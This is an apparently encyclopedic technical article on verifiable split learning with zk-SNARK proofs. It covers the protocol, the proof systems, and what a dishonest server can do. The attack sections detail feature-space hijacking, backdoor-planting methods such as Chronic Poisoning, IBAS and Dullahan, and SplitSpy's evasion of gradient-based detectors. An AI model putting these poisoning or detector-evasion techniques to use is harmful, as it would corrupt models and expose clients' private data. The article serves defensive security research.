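# Verifiable split learning with zk-SNARK proofs

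## Split learning and succinct proofs

Split learning is a way of training a neural network that is divided between two parties. A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which uses adjustable parameters, called weights, to turn one list of numbers into another. Training changes the weights step by step until the outputs of the last layer are close to known correct answers, called labels. In split learning, the client holds the data and runs the first layers, and a remote server with more computing power runs the rest. The client keeps the raw data and sends the server only the output of its own last layer. The server sends back the numbers the client needs to adjust its weights.

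The client cannot tell from the returned numbers alone whether the server computed them as agreed. In verifiable split learning, the server also sends a zk-SNARK, a short cryptographic proof that a computation was done correctly. The client can check this proof without redoing the work or learning the server's weights.

Gupta and Raskar (2018) introduced split learning in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*. They had in mind health care and finance, where data holders often may not share their data and lack the computing power to train a large network alone. In their design, the server chooses the architecture and keeps some of the weights needed to use the trained network. More recent work applies the method to fine-tuning language models (further training an existing text model on specialised data), which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) review in *A Survey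 on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, and to generative models on edge devices, as in *A Distributed Generative AI Approach for Heterogeneous Multi-Domain Environments* (2025). *ZKSL*, by Zheng, Wei and colleagues, also extends it to banks, insurers and public agencies that hold different facts about the same people.

### One round of training

The layer where the network divides is the cut layer. Write $f_c$ for the client's layers, with weights $w_c$, and $f_s$ for the server partition, the layers that the server holds, with weights $w_s$. For an input $x$ the whole network is then

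$$f(x) = f_s(f_c(x; w_c); w_s).$$

A round is one training step on a batch $B$ of examples $(x_i, y_i)$, where $y_i$ is the label of $x_i$. In the notation of *Verifiable Split Learning via zk-SNARKs* (Alaa, González Ferreiro and colleagues, 2025), a round runs as follows.

1. The client computes $z_i = f_c(x_i; w_c)$ and sends it to the server. These are the cut activations, or "smashed data" in much of the literature.
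2. The server finishes the forward pass, $\hat{y}_i = f_s(z_i; w_s)$, and computes the loss $L_i = \ell(\hat{y}_i, y_i)$, a number that measures how far the prediction lies from the label.
3. The server runs the backward pass. It computes $g_{w_s}^{(i)} = \nabla_{w_s} L_i$, which describes how the loss responds to small changes in its own weights, and $g_z^{(i)} = \nabla_{z_i} L_i$, which does the same for the cut activations. Only $g_z^{(i)}$ goes back to the client.
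4. The client carries this gradient through its own layers with the chain rule: $g_{w_c}^{(i)} = \left(\nabla_{w_c} f_c(x_i; w_c)\right)^{\top} g_z^{(i)}$.
5. Both sides move their weights a small step $\eta$ against the average gradient:

$$w_s \leftarrow w_s - \eta \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} g_{w_s}^{(i)}, \qquad w_c \leftarrow w_c - \eta \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} g_{w_c}^{(i)}.$$

The loss depends on $y_i$, so the server also needs the labels. In Gupta and Raskar's algorithm, the client sends them with the cut activations.

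Splitting the network does not change the arithmetic. Applying $f_c$ and then $f_s$ is the same as applying $f$, and by the chain rule, the two backward passes together equal one backward pass through the whole network. Gupta and Raskar conclude that the procedure gives the same result as ordinary training on one machine. Their experiments support this, with 92.43% accuracy against 92.45% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and 57.1% both ways on the much larger ImageNet. The argument assumes that each side performs its steps as written, but the protocol gives neither side a way to check that the other has done so.

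When there are several clients, the server keeps one partition and trains it on the cut activations from all of them. In the original scheme, the clients take turns, and each passes its updated layers to the next. Later schemes let the clients work in parallel.

### Who holds the labels

The sharing of labels is awkward in the very settings for which Gupta and Raskar designed the method, since the label in a medical data set may be the diagnosis. They therefore sketch a second arrangement, which Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018), in *Split learning for health*, describe as the U-shaped configuration. The client keeps the last layers as well as the first, and the server holds only the middle. With $f_t$ for the client's last layers and $w_t$ for their weights, the network becomes

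$$f(x) = f_t(f_s(f_c(x; w_c); w_s); w_t).$$

The server now computes $u_i = f_s(z_i; w_s)$ and returns it. The client finishes the forward pass, computes the loss from labels that stay on its machine, and sends the gradient $g_u^{(i)} = \nabla_{u_i} L_i$ to the server. The server backpropagates this gradient through its layers, updates $w_s$, and returns $g_z^{(i)}$ as before.

| | Basic variant | U-shaped variant |
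|---|---|---|
| Client sends | cut activations $z_i$ and labels $y_i$ | cut activations $z_i$, then the gradient $g_u^{(i)}$ |
| Client receives | the gradient $g_z^{(i)}$ | the server's output $u_i$, then the gradient $g_z^{(i)}$ |
| Loss computed by | server | client |

In a U-shaped round, activations and gradients each cross the network twice, so Liu and colleagues put the communication volume at double that of a basic round. The client also has two messages from the server to check instead of one. But the server's task is simpler to describe, because it no longer involves the loss function or the labels, only a forward and a backward pass through a stack of layers.

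Recent work leans towards the U shape. *ZORRO* (2025), which combines split learning with zero-knowledge proofs, and *LightSplit* (2026), a scheme for protecting the client's data, both adopt it to protect the labels. The benefit is smaller for language models. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, point out that a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, so its labels are its input shifted by one position. A server that has a copy of the client's last layers can itself run them on $u_i$ and recover much of the text.

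Unlike the standard round, their protocol keeps the server's layers frozen and trains only the client's layers at the two ends of the network. The server still has to run the forward and backward passes, but it doesn't update any weights, so there is no weight update to verify.

### What the client can check by itself

Take the gradient that the client receives in the basic variant. By the chain rule,

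$$g_z^{(i)} = \left(\frac{\partial f_s(z_i; w_s)}{\partial z_i}\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\hat{y}_i}\, \ell(\hat{y}_i, y_i).$$

The client has $z_i$ and $y_i$, but not the prediction $\hat{y}_i$ or the matrix of derivatives in front, both of which depend on the server's weights.

A toy case shows how little a client can learn from the gradient alone. Let the server partition be a single multiplication, $\hat{y} = w_s z$, with loss $\frac{1}{2}(\hat{y} - y)^2$, and let $z = y = 1$. The correct gradient is $g_z = w_s(w_s - 1)$. A returned value of 2 is correct if $w_s = 2$ or $w_s = -1$, and a returned value of 6 is correct if $w_s = 3$. Every number from $-\frac{1}{4}$ upwards is correct for some weight, so a client that does not know the weight can rule out only values below $-\frac{1}{4}$.

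In the U-shaped variant, the client knows one factor because it computed $g_u^{(i)}$ itself. It still lacks the derivatives of the server partition and cannot recompute $u_i$. Sending the same activations again would not help much, since a dishonest server can repeat its answer.

If the server published its weights, a client could check the server's work by recomputing it, but it would then be doing the work it wanted to hand over. Vepakomma and colleagues report that training an image network called VGG with 100 clients required 0.1548 teraflops (trillions of arithmetic operations) per client under split learning, against 29.4 under federated learning, where every client trains the full network locally. A client that recomputed the server's work would need close to the larger figure, which is about 190 times the smaller. With several clients, it also could not track the server's weights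 on its own, because $w_s$ changes after every round and the changes depend on cut activations that other clients sent.

Publishing the model is often not an option anyway. According to Jin and colleagues, a participant in fine-tuning cannot hold the complete model if the owner regards the weights as proprietary or the participant's hardware cannot load them. With open weights, only the hardware limit remains, but it is enough to keep a hospital with one graphics card from loading the model.

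So the client accepts the server's messages without verifying them, and a dishonest server can exploit this, for instance through training hijacking, where it sends gradients of its own objective. Alaa and colleagues note that the server must also accept cut activations with no evidence that the client produced them from real data with the agreed layers.

### Proofs of a computation

Cryptographers studied this situation before split learning existed. Groth's *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments* describes a client that outsources a complicated task to a cloud server and wants evidence that the result is correct. The server can send a proof with the result, but this makes sense only if checking the proof takes far less work than doing the task.

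The prover makes the proof and the verifier checks it. Here the server is the prover and the client is the verifier. A proof establishes a statement, which is the exact claim that, for given public inputs $\varphi$, there is a witness $\omega$ such that the pair satisfies a relation $R$. (Groth and many others use "statement" for $\varphi$ itself.) The verifier knows $\varphi$, but only the prover knows $\omega$. In split learning, the public inputs would include the messages between the parties, and the witness would include the server's weights.

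A zk-SNARK consists of three algorithms:

- $\mathsf{Setup}(R) \rightarrow (pk, vk)$ takes the relation and returns a proving key and a verification key.
- $\mathsf{Prove}(pk, \varphi, \omega) \rightarrow \pi$ takes the proving key, the public inputs and the witness, and returns a proof.
- $\mathsf{Verify}(vk, \varphi, \pi)$ returns accept or reject. The witness does not appear here.

In many systems, Setup also produces a secret called the trapdoor. Anyone who knows it can make proofs of false statements that the verifier accepts. Somebody therefore has to run Setup honestly and destroy the trapdoor, hence the term "trusted setup". A server that ran Setup alone could keep the trapdoor and use it to convince its client of false statements.

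An age check is an everyday example. Google has released a library of such proofs for digital identity cards. Shelat (2026) explains in *Our latest Linux Foundation Europe donation* that with it, a user can prove to a website that they are over 18 and share nothing else. The user's phone is the prover and the website is the verifier. The public inputs are today's date and the key of the authority that issues the cards. The witness is the card, including its date of birth and signature.

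**Completeness** means that an honest prover with a true statement always succeeds. An adult with a valid card gets in.

**Soundness** means that a cheating prover cannot make a false statement pass, except with negligible probability. For example, a sixteen-year-old cannot pass an adults-only age check, however they program their phone. A SNARK is sound against provers with realistic computing power, but one with unlimited power could in principle find a passing proof of a false statement.

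**Zero knowledge** means that the proof reveals nothing about the witness beyond the truth of the statement. The website learns that the user is over 18 without learning the birthday. The formal definition requires a simulator, an algorithm that uses the trapdoor instead of the witness to produce proofs that nobody can tell from real ones. Proofs that can be made without the witness cannot contain information about it.

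**Succinctness** means that the proof is short and quick to check even when the computation is long. It matters a great deal for a client that has handed over most of a neural network, but little for a small computation such as an age check.

Groth's definition of a SNARK requires a stronger form of soundness, called knowledge soundness. Whenever a prover produces an accepting proof, an extractor with full access to the prover's internal state must be able to compute a valid witness. This means the prover must in effect possess a witness, beyond one merely existing. Knowledge soundness is still insufficient by itself in the toy network, because a server that wants to return 6 can use $w_s = 3$ as its witness and truthfully prove that some weight gives this gradient. The statement must therefore also tie the witness to weights that the server fixed earlier, using a commitment, a short string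 that prevents later changes.

The time needed to verify a succinct proof can still grow with the number of public inputs. Carolino, Nussbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Bottlenecks in Computing ZK Proofs on a GPU*, describe verification in the two most common systems as taking constant time. That time is constant in the length of the computation, but the verifier must also read the public inputs, and in Groth's scheme it performs an exponentiation, which is an expensive operation, for each one. An age check has only a handful of public inputs, while a batch of cut activations can have a million.

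### Three families of proof systems

All SNARKs first rewrite the computation as a circuit, a set of equations over a finite field (usually the integers modulo a large prime). They differ in how they prove that the equations hold.

Groth's own construction, now known as Groth16, gives the smallest proofs. A proof consists of three points on elliptic curves, and the verifier checks one equation between them. *Need for zkSpeed* (Daftardar, Bünz and colleagues, 2025) gives the size as 188 bytes. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) reports 256 bytes, presumably because of a different curve or encoding. Every circuit needs its own trusted setup. The weights are inputs to the circuit, so one setup can serve a whole training run, but a different cut layer, a wider layer or a larger batch would need a new one.

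PLONK removes this restriction because a single setup serves every circuit up to some maximum size. It arranges the computation as a table of simple gates and encodes the columns as polynomials. The prover fixes these with a polynomial commitment and can then prove a polynomial's value at a chosen point without revealing the rest. Many parties can run the setup together, and according to Daftardar and colleagues, a universal setup like this is secure as long as one of them is honest. A client that takes part therefore need not rely on anyone else's honesty. PLONK proofs are moderately larger than Groth16 proofs. On the same tiny circuit of 73 constraints, *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* measured 768 bytes for PLONK and 256 for Groth16. Zheng and colleagues build on PLONK partly for its reusable setup.

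The sum-check systems aim at a fast prover. Their core is an old protocol for verifying a claim of the form

$$\sum_{x \in \{0,1\}^{\ell}} g(x) = t,$$

where $g$ is a polynomial in $\ell$ variables. Checking this directly takes $2^{\ell}$ evaluations. In the protocol the prover instead sums over all variables but one and sends the resulting one-variable polynomial $g_1$. The verifier checks that $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = t$, picks a random field element $r_1$, and asks for a proof that $g_1(r_1)$ is the right value of the sum with the first variable set to $r_1$. That is the same kind of claim with one variable fewer. After $\ell$ repetitions the verifier has to evaluate $g$ at a single random point. A prover who starts from a false total has to send a false polynomial, and two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree in at most $d$ places, so in a field of $2^{128}$ elements or more the lie has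 practically no chance of surviving. To make the proof non-interactive, the prover derives the "random" choices from a hash of its own earlier messages.

The prover's work in sum-check grows in proportion to the size of the circuit, while the transform used in Groth16 and PLONK grows somewhat faster, as $n \log n$. Sum-check also reduces the amount of data that the prover must commit to, which matters because committing takes a lot of computation. Thaler (2025), in *Sum-check Is All You Need*, regards this as the common feature of fast SNARKs. The rest of the prover's work has shrunk enough that sum-check has become the bottleneck in some systems. Dao, DeStefano and colleagues (2026), in *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving*, report that it takes 65 to 70% of the prover's time on long runs of Jolt, a system for proving the execution of ordinary programs.

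Sum-check proofs are longer because their length grows at least with the logarithm of the computation's size (ZKProof, 2020). Their length also depends on the commitment scheme used with the protocol. Daftardar and colleagues give about 5 kilobytes for HyperPlonk and 8 megabytes for Orion, which has a fast prover and needs no trusted setup. HyperPlonk combines sum-check with PLONK's gates and universal setup, so the boundaries between the families are not sharp. Google's age-check library also uses sum-check and has a linear-time prover, according to slides presented at the IETF, the body that sets internet standards.

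An 8-megabyte proof is prohibitively large for a blockchain, where thousands of machines store and check each proof. In split learning, each proof has one verifier, which already exchanges large amounts of data with the prover. A batch of 64 images with 16,384 cut activations each, at four bytes per number, comes to about 4 megabytes in each direction. The server's proving time therefore matters much more than whether a proof takes 256 bytes or 5 kilobytes.

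## What a dishonest server can do

A server can return wrong values by accident. A memory error, a bug in the backward pass or an outdated copy of the weights corrupts the gradient $g_z^{(i)}$ just as tampering does, and the client is no better able to detect the error.

A server that sells computing time may also cheat to save money, by running its layers at lower precision than agreed, backpropagating only part of each batch, or skipping the weight update. In the toy network $\hat{y} = w_s z$ with $z = y = 1$ and $w_s = 3$, the client should receive the gradient 6, and the server should then update its own weight. The gradient for that weight is 2, so a step size of 0.1 takes $w_s$ to 2.8. If the next example also has $z = y = 1$, the client should receive $2.8 \times 1.8 = 5.04$. A server that skipped the update sends 6 again, and the client cannot tell whether 6 or 5.04 is correct.

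Research on attacks has largely overlooked servers that merely do less work than their clients pay for. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak et al., 2025) sorts the published attacks into data reconstruction, label inference, property inference and model manipulation. Such a server fits none of these categories well, because it is not trying to obtain the data or damage the model. The paper does list the lack of robust ways to verify the training process among the limitations of split learning.

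Some servers may want to damage the model. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (Khan and Michalas, 2025) describes untargeted poisoning, which lowers the model's overall accuracy. One example is SLADV, in which the adversary (typically the server) modifies the model updates so that the model makes wrong predictions. A subtler attack leaves accuracy unchanged and plants a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give a chosen answer to inputs that carry a certain mark.

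Finally, the server can hijack training. The client updates its layers using the gradients the server returns, so the server can steer what those layers learn. This can expose the data that split learning is meant to keep private.

### The feature-space hijacking attack

*Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020) introduced the best-known hijacking attack. The server needs only data of the same general kind as the client's, such as public photographs of faces if the client trains on faces. It doesn't need to know the client's architecture, weights or task. It uses this data to train three networks of its own.

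Two of them form an autoencoder. An encoder $e$ turns an image into a list of numbers, and a decoder $d$ rebuilds the image from that list. The server trains the pair on public images $x'$ until $d(e(x')) \approx x'$. It can then decode anything in the encoder's format, so it has to get the client's layers to produce that format.

The direct method would be to penalise the distance between $f_c(x)$ and $e(x)$, but the server does not have the private image $x$ and cannot compute $e(x)$. It therefore trains a third network, the discriminator $D$, which receives a list of numbers and estimates the probability that the encoder produced it and not the client. The server adjusts $D$ to minimise

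$$\log\big(1 - D(e(x'))\big) + \log D(f_c(x)),$$

which pushes $D$ towards 1 on the encoder's outputs and towards 0 on the client's. In place of the agreed gradient, it sends the client

$$g_z = \nabla_z \log\big(1 - D(z)\big).$$

The client applies the chain rule and updates its weights as usual. Each step makes the client's cut activations a little harder for $D$ to tell from the encoder's outputs. This is the setup of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce outputs that a second cannot distinguish from a reference set. The client's layers act as the first network without the client's knowledge. When the two sets of activations overlap, the server computes $d(z_i)$ to get an approximate copy of $x_i$.

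Keeping the labels on the client does not prevent the attack. In the U-shaped variant, the server must first return the activations $u_i$, which it can forge. It then ignores the gradient $g_u^{(i)}$ that the client sends and returns the discriminator's gradient as $g_z^{(i)}$. Pasquini and colleagues state that the attack performs identically in this setting. The client computes a genuine loss from its labels, but the resulting gradient can reach its first layers only through the server, which discards it.

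A falling loss does not show a client that the server is honest, because the server can use extra computation to train an honest copy of its layers alongside the attack and return that copy's outputs. Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2022) note in *SplitGuard* that a server can likewise pass accuracy tests by keeping a legitimate model for that purpose. They also tried having the client train a simple classifier on its own cut activations, hoping that accuracy would be low if the layers had been hijacked. On CIFAR-10, the classifier reached 28.26% after honest training and 28.88% after training on random labels, so its accuracy could not be used to tell the two apart.

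The attack needs few training rounds. Pasquini and colleagues tested it on a client network cut at four different depths. Reconstructions became accurate within about 1,000 rounds on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), while Omniglot (handwritten characters in 1,623 classes) took about 2,000 and CelebA (celebrity portraits) about 3,000. With 64 images in a batch, 1,000 rounds is little more than one pass through MNIST. A deeper cut slowed the attack but hardly changed the final quality of the reconstructions. If clients rely on the server to report the model's performance, the server can report poor progress to get as many rounds as it needs. The number of rounds the attack needs also matters for schemes that delay the proof.

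The server's public data does not have to closely match the client's private data. The attack on CelebA worked almost as well with UTKFace, a face collection with a much wider spread of ages and ethnicities. When the researchers removed all images of one digit from the server's copy of MNIST, the server could still reconstruct the client's images of that digit. To infer only one attribute, the server can replace the decoder with a classifier. In the experiments, this inferred the recorded gender of the people in the photographs with more than 90% accuracy.

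Defences that obscure the data do not solve the problem, because the server still decides what the client's layers learn. Pasquini and colleagues found that penalising statistical dependence between images and activations during training was ineffective. Erdoğan and colleagues review work in which adding noise to the received gradients only delayed the attack.

All of this evidence concerns images, and there is less for language models. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026), a collection of tests for split language-model systems, includes a malicious server whose crafted computation makes the returned gradients easier to decode than honest ones, but that test used a synthetic stand-in rather than a real model.

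### Backdoors

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to add marked examples with a false label to the training data, such as images of cats with a small white square in the corner and the label "dog". A split-learning server has no access to the training data, and early attempts to plant a backdoor without it gave weak results. More recent attacks succeed, and they differ in which part of the training they tamper with.

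*Chronic Poisoning* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that works through the client's layers. The server trains normally for a while and uses its own layers to build a shadow model, an imitation of the client's part that also encodes marked images in a distinctive way. It then uses a discriminator, as in feature-space hijacking, to pull the client's layers towards the shadow model. It also mixes in the gradient of the agreed loss to avoid damaging the main task. The experiments used ResNet18, a standard image network, with ten clients. On MNIST, a server with 500 images of its own got marked images classified as it wished 92.8% of the time. On CIFAR-10, with 2,500 images, the rate was 91.8%.

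Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 99.1% to 94.3% in one case and from 93.9% to 88.2% in another. Yu and colleagues call this a limited impact, which seems to understate a loss of about five points. But the client usually doesn't know what accuracy honest training would have reached, so it usually can't notice the loss.

The attack in *IBAS* (Xi, Peng and Tang, 2025) uses no discriminator. The server trains a "parrot" model to imitate the client's layers and runs marked images through it. It then swaps the resulting activations, with the target label attached, for a few of those the client sent, and carries out the forward and backward pass as agreed on the altered batch. On CIFAR-10, with one swap in each batch of 32, the backdoor succeeded 78% to 99% of the time, depending on the type of mark. Accuracy was between 84.2% and 86.3%, compared with 87.2% without an attack. The method as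 described needs the basic variant, because the server must replace labels as well as activations.

*Dullahan* (Pu, Ding and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, attacks the U-shaped variant without altering training. The server behaves honestly until training ends and records the client's activations from the last pass through the data.

1. It trains a surrogate of the client's first layers, using a discriminator to match the surrogate's outputs to the recorded activations. No gradient goes to the client in this step.
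2. It runs images with and without the mark through the surrogate and picks out the 50 or so activation values that the mark changes most.
3. It groups the outputs of its own partition into clusters, one per class, and finds the cluster that belongs to the class it wants. This replaces the labels it doesn't have.
4. It retrains the server partition so that the marked activation values lead to that cluster, while the recorded activations still give their old outputs.

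Across three networks and three image sets, the backdoor succeeded in 75.4% to 100% of cases, and accuracy fell by at most 1.18 percentage points. The server had auxiliary data amounting to about a tenth of the training set. Neither inspecting gradients nor proving each training round could catch this attack, because every gradient the client received was correct.

### Detecting hijacking from the gradients

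Several groups have looked for statistical signs of hijacking in the gradients. The formula above for the hijacker's gradient contains no label, which suggests where to start.

**SplitGuard**, the first such test, exploits this by lying to the server. Now and then the client sends a batch with randomised labels. In honest training, wrong labels push the model away from what it has learned, so the resulting gradients should be larger than usual and point in another direction. A hijacker's gradients should not change. Let $F$ be the gradients from the false batches, and split the regular ones at random into $R_1$ and $R_2$, with $R$ for both together. Write $\theta(A,B)$ for the angle between the summed gradients of two sets, and $d(A,B)$ for the difference between their average lengths. The client computes

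$$S = \frac{\theta(F,R)\, d(F,R) - \theta(R_1,R_2)\, d(R_1,R_2)}{d(F,R) + d(R_1,R_2) + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1. A high score points to an honest server.

Erdoğan and colleagues ran the first pass through the data 100 times with a hijacking server and 100 times with an honest one, on four image sets. The test caught every attack, but how often it flagged an honest server depended on the decision rule. A fast rule, which flags the server if the latest score is below 0.9 after a fixed early point, flagged 1% of honest runs on MNIST but 90% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. A slower rule, which averages the scores in groups of five and takes a majority vote, flagged only 11% of honest runs on CIFAR-100. Even honest training looks suspicious early in a hard task, because a network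 that has barely learned to classify is almost as wrong with true labels as with random ones.

The slow rule takes more than half of the first pass, or over 500 rounds, to give a result. By then the attacker has blurred images, which on the harder sets lack the distinguishing features of the originals. Against the fast rule, the attacker gets little more than noise, so a client with very sensitive data might accept the fast rule's false alarms.

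**SplitSpy**, introduced in *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose* (Fu, Ma and colleagues, 2023), is an attack designed to evade SplitGuard. SplitGuard assumes that false labels cause large errors in an honest model, so a dishonest server can keep an honest model and use those errors to find the false labels. SplitSpy ranks samples by the probability the honest model gives to the label the client sent, and treats the lowest 10% to 40% as fakes. This share shrinks as the model improves. The server returns the honest model's gradients for the suspected fakes and the hijacking gradient for all other samples. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA, SplitSpy's SplitGuard scores fell in the range of honest training.

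SplitSpy's reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images were about as good as those of the original attack without any defence. Both had a structural similarity to the real images of roughly 0.66, where 1 would be identical, compared with 0.09 when SplitGuard had stopped the original attack. A server without the labels can guess them first, and Fu and colleagues point to a label-inference method that reaches 97.5% accuracy after one pass. However, the samples that SplitSpy treats as fakes do not advance the hijacking, and *Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection* (2024) describes SplitSpy as uniformly weaker than the original attack when no client uses SplitGuard.

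With **Gradients Scrutinizer**, from the same paper by Fu and colleagues, the client sends nothing unusual, so the server has nothing to detect. For each batch, the client computes the cosine similarity of every pair of returned gradients, which measures how closely their directions match. It then uses the labels it knows to compare same-label pairs with different-label pairs. In honest classification training, the gradients for two cats tend to point in similar directions, and those for a cat and a truck in different ones. If the server is hijacking the training, the gap in similarity between the two groups should close.

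The client combines three measurements into a score: the gap between the two averages, the overlap between the two ranges, and how smoothly the averages change over time. The score includes smoothness because GAN training is less stable than ordinary training. A score below 0.49 counts as hijacking. Checks start at step 50 and use a window of ten steps, so the earliest possible alarm is at step 59. The test raised the alarm at that step on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet, long before the attacker had recognisable images.

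Fu and colleagues support the test with a proof that the expected gradient under hijacking is the same for every label. The proof relies on the absence of any label from the formula for the hijacker's gradient. That is not quite enough, since the gradient depends on the activations, which differ between cats and trucks, and a discriminator could well treat them differently on average. The case for the test is therefore mainly experimental, and the experiments are fairly tough. Fu and colleagues also tried attackers who know the test, such as a server that mixes 80% honest gradient with 20% hijacking gradient. On MNIST and CelebA, this server looked honest at first, but as the model learned, the honest part shrank, the hijacking part became dominant, and the test detected the attack. They report that the test detected all four of their adapted attacks.

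**SplitOut** replaces these hand-made scores with a standard method for finding outliers. In the version of Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues (2023), in *SplitOut*, the client first trains a copy of the whole network on about 1% of its data, which for MNIST means nine batches, and keeps the resulting gradients as examples of honest behaviour. It then compares the server's gradients with them. For each new gradient $p$ it computes the local outlier factor

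$$\mathrm{LOF}(p) = \frac{\text{average density around the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } p}{\text{density around } p},$$

where density is high when the neighbours lie close. A value near 1 means that $p$ sits among its neighbours like any other point, and a clearly larger value marks an outlier. If most of the last ten gradients are outliers, the client stops training.

The table compares SplitOut with SplitGuard over 100 runs of the first pass. Both caught every run of the original hijacking attack, but they differed in false alarms and in speed, measured as the share of the first pass that elapsed before the alarm.

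| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SplitGuard, fast rule: false alarms | 1% | 9% | 20% | 90% |
| SplitGuard, fast rule: time to alarm | 1.6% | 1.6% | 11% | 12% |
| SplitGuard, voting rule: false alarms | 0% | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| SplitGuard, voting rule: time to alarm | 55% | 55% | 70% | 65% |
| SplitOut: false alarms | 0% | 0% | 2% | 14% |
| SplitOut: time to alarm | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

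SplitOut thus matches the slow rule's reliability after about ten rounds. It also detected every run of SplitSpy and an earlier backdoor attack from Yu's group, and at least 98% of the runs in which the server averaged the honest and hijacking objectives.

The drawback is that the client must briefly run the entire network. A client that does not know the server's architecture can use a smaller stand-in. In the experiment with a stand-in, the test still caught all attacks, but the client used 75% of its data for the preparation, and false alarms were 4% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on CIFAR-100. Running the entire network is practical for a hospital that trains a small image classifier, but not for one that turned to split learning because its hardware could not load the model.

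### What the tests miss

Liu and colleagues' 2026 survey still discusses SplitGuard, Gradients Scrutinizer and SplitOut as the defences against training hijacking, but there are newer attacks. *Server-Enforced Watermarking in U-Shaped Split Federated Learning* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which the server owns the model and isn't an attacker in the usual sense. The server steers the client's layers so that their activations carry a secret bit string, which could later prove ownership. To do this, it adds the watermark's gradient to the honest gradient and caps its size relative to the honest part. The watermark escaped the gradient anomaly detector tested in the paper, so the client's layers learned something that the client had not agreed to and could not see.

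The backdoor attacks expose other gaps in detection. IBAS returns gradients that do depend on labels, so Xi and colleagues argue that SplitGuard and Gradients Scrutinizer would miss it, although they did not run either detector. SplitOut compares all gradients with honest ones from the start of training. Its creators say that they have not tested attacks that begin later, and that honest gradients from a later pass might themselves look like outliers. Backdoor attacks normally do begin later. Yu and colleagues train honestly for 10 passes on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10 before implanting a backdoor, and IBAS by default begins in the eleventh pass.

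Better thresholds would not close these gaps, because each test detects only a particular trace, such as gradients that ignore the labels or lie far from a sample of honest ones. A server that computes at reduced precision, or skips its weight update in every third round, sends gradients that depend on the labels and lie close to the correct ones, so a statistical test would have difficulty detecting the deviation. Catching every wrong value would require comparing it with the correct one, which the client lacks the resources to compute. Passing every test shows that the gradients do not look like a known attack, but the server may still not have applied the agreed layers, with the weights left by the previous round, to the activations the client sent.

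## What the server has to prove

To rule out deviations by the server, a proof must cover everything the server does in a round. A SNARK proves equations between particular values, so the correctness of the server's work has to be expressed as equations. Three relations are enough, one each for the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update.

### The three relations

Write $w^{(t)}$ for the server's weights at the start of round $t$. Before the client sends anything, the server gives it a commitment $C_t = \mathsf{Com}(w^{(t)}; \rho_t)$, where $\rho_t$ is a random number that the server keeps to itself. The commitment must be binding, which means that the server cannot find other weights that produce the same $C_t$. If the weights are secret it must also be hiding, which means that $C_t$ reveals nothing about them. In the U-shaped variant, the server then has to prove, for the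 weights inside $C_t$ and every example $i$ in the batch:

$$\text{forward:}\qquad u_i = f_s(z_i; w^{(t)})$$

$$\text{backward:}\qquad g_z^{(i)} = \left(\frac{\partial f_s(z_i; w^{(t)})}{\partial z_i}\right)^{\top} g_u^{(i)}$$

$$\text{update:}\qquad w^{(t+1)} = w^{(t)} - \frac{\eta}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} g_{w_s}^{(i)}, \qquad C_{t+1} = \mathsf{Com}(w^{(t+1)}; \rho_{t+1})$$

Here $g_{w_s}^{(i)}$ is the gradient for the server's weights, which the server obtains from $g_u^{(i)}$ in the same backward pass. In the basic variant, the server computes the loss itself, so the gradient of the agreed loss, $\nabla_{\hat{y}_i}\,\ell(\hat{y}_i, y_i)$, replaces $g_u^{(i)}$.

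| | U-shaped variant | Basic variant |
|---|---|---|
| Public inputs from the client | $z_i$, $g_u^{(i)}$ | $z_i$, $y_i$ |
| Public inputs from the server | $u_i$, $g_z^{(i)}$, $C_t$, $C_{t+1}$ | $g_z^{(i)}$, $C_t$, $C_{t+1}$ |
| Witness | old and new weights, $\rho_t$, $\rho_{t+1}$, all intermediate values | the same, and the predictions $\hat{y}_i$ |

The relation that the server proves includes the type and size of its layers, so the client learns them. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) lists this exposure of the architecture as a limitation of its system, which proves ordinary training that is not split between parties.

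### A layer small enough to check by hand

Let the server partition be a single layer that computes $u = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wz + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} -6 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad z = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the forward pass, the server computes $Wz + b = (5 - 6,\; 7 + 0) = (-1, 7)$ and returns $u = (0, 7)$.

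The client runs the rest of the network and sends back the gradient $g_u = (1, 2)$. ReLU passes a gradient on only where its input was positive. The first input was $-1$, so $(1, 2)$ becomes $(0, 2)$, and the gradient at the cut is $g_z = W^{\top}(0, 2) = (2, 8)$.

For the update, the gradient for $W$ is the product of $(0, 2)$ with $z$, and the gradient for $b$ is $(0, 2)$ itself. With a learning rate of 0.5, the new weights are

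$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix} - 0.5 \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 6 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b' = \begin{pmatrix} -6 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

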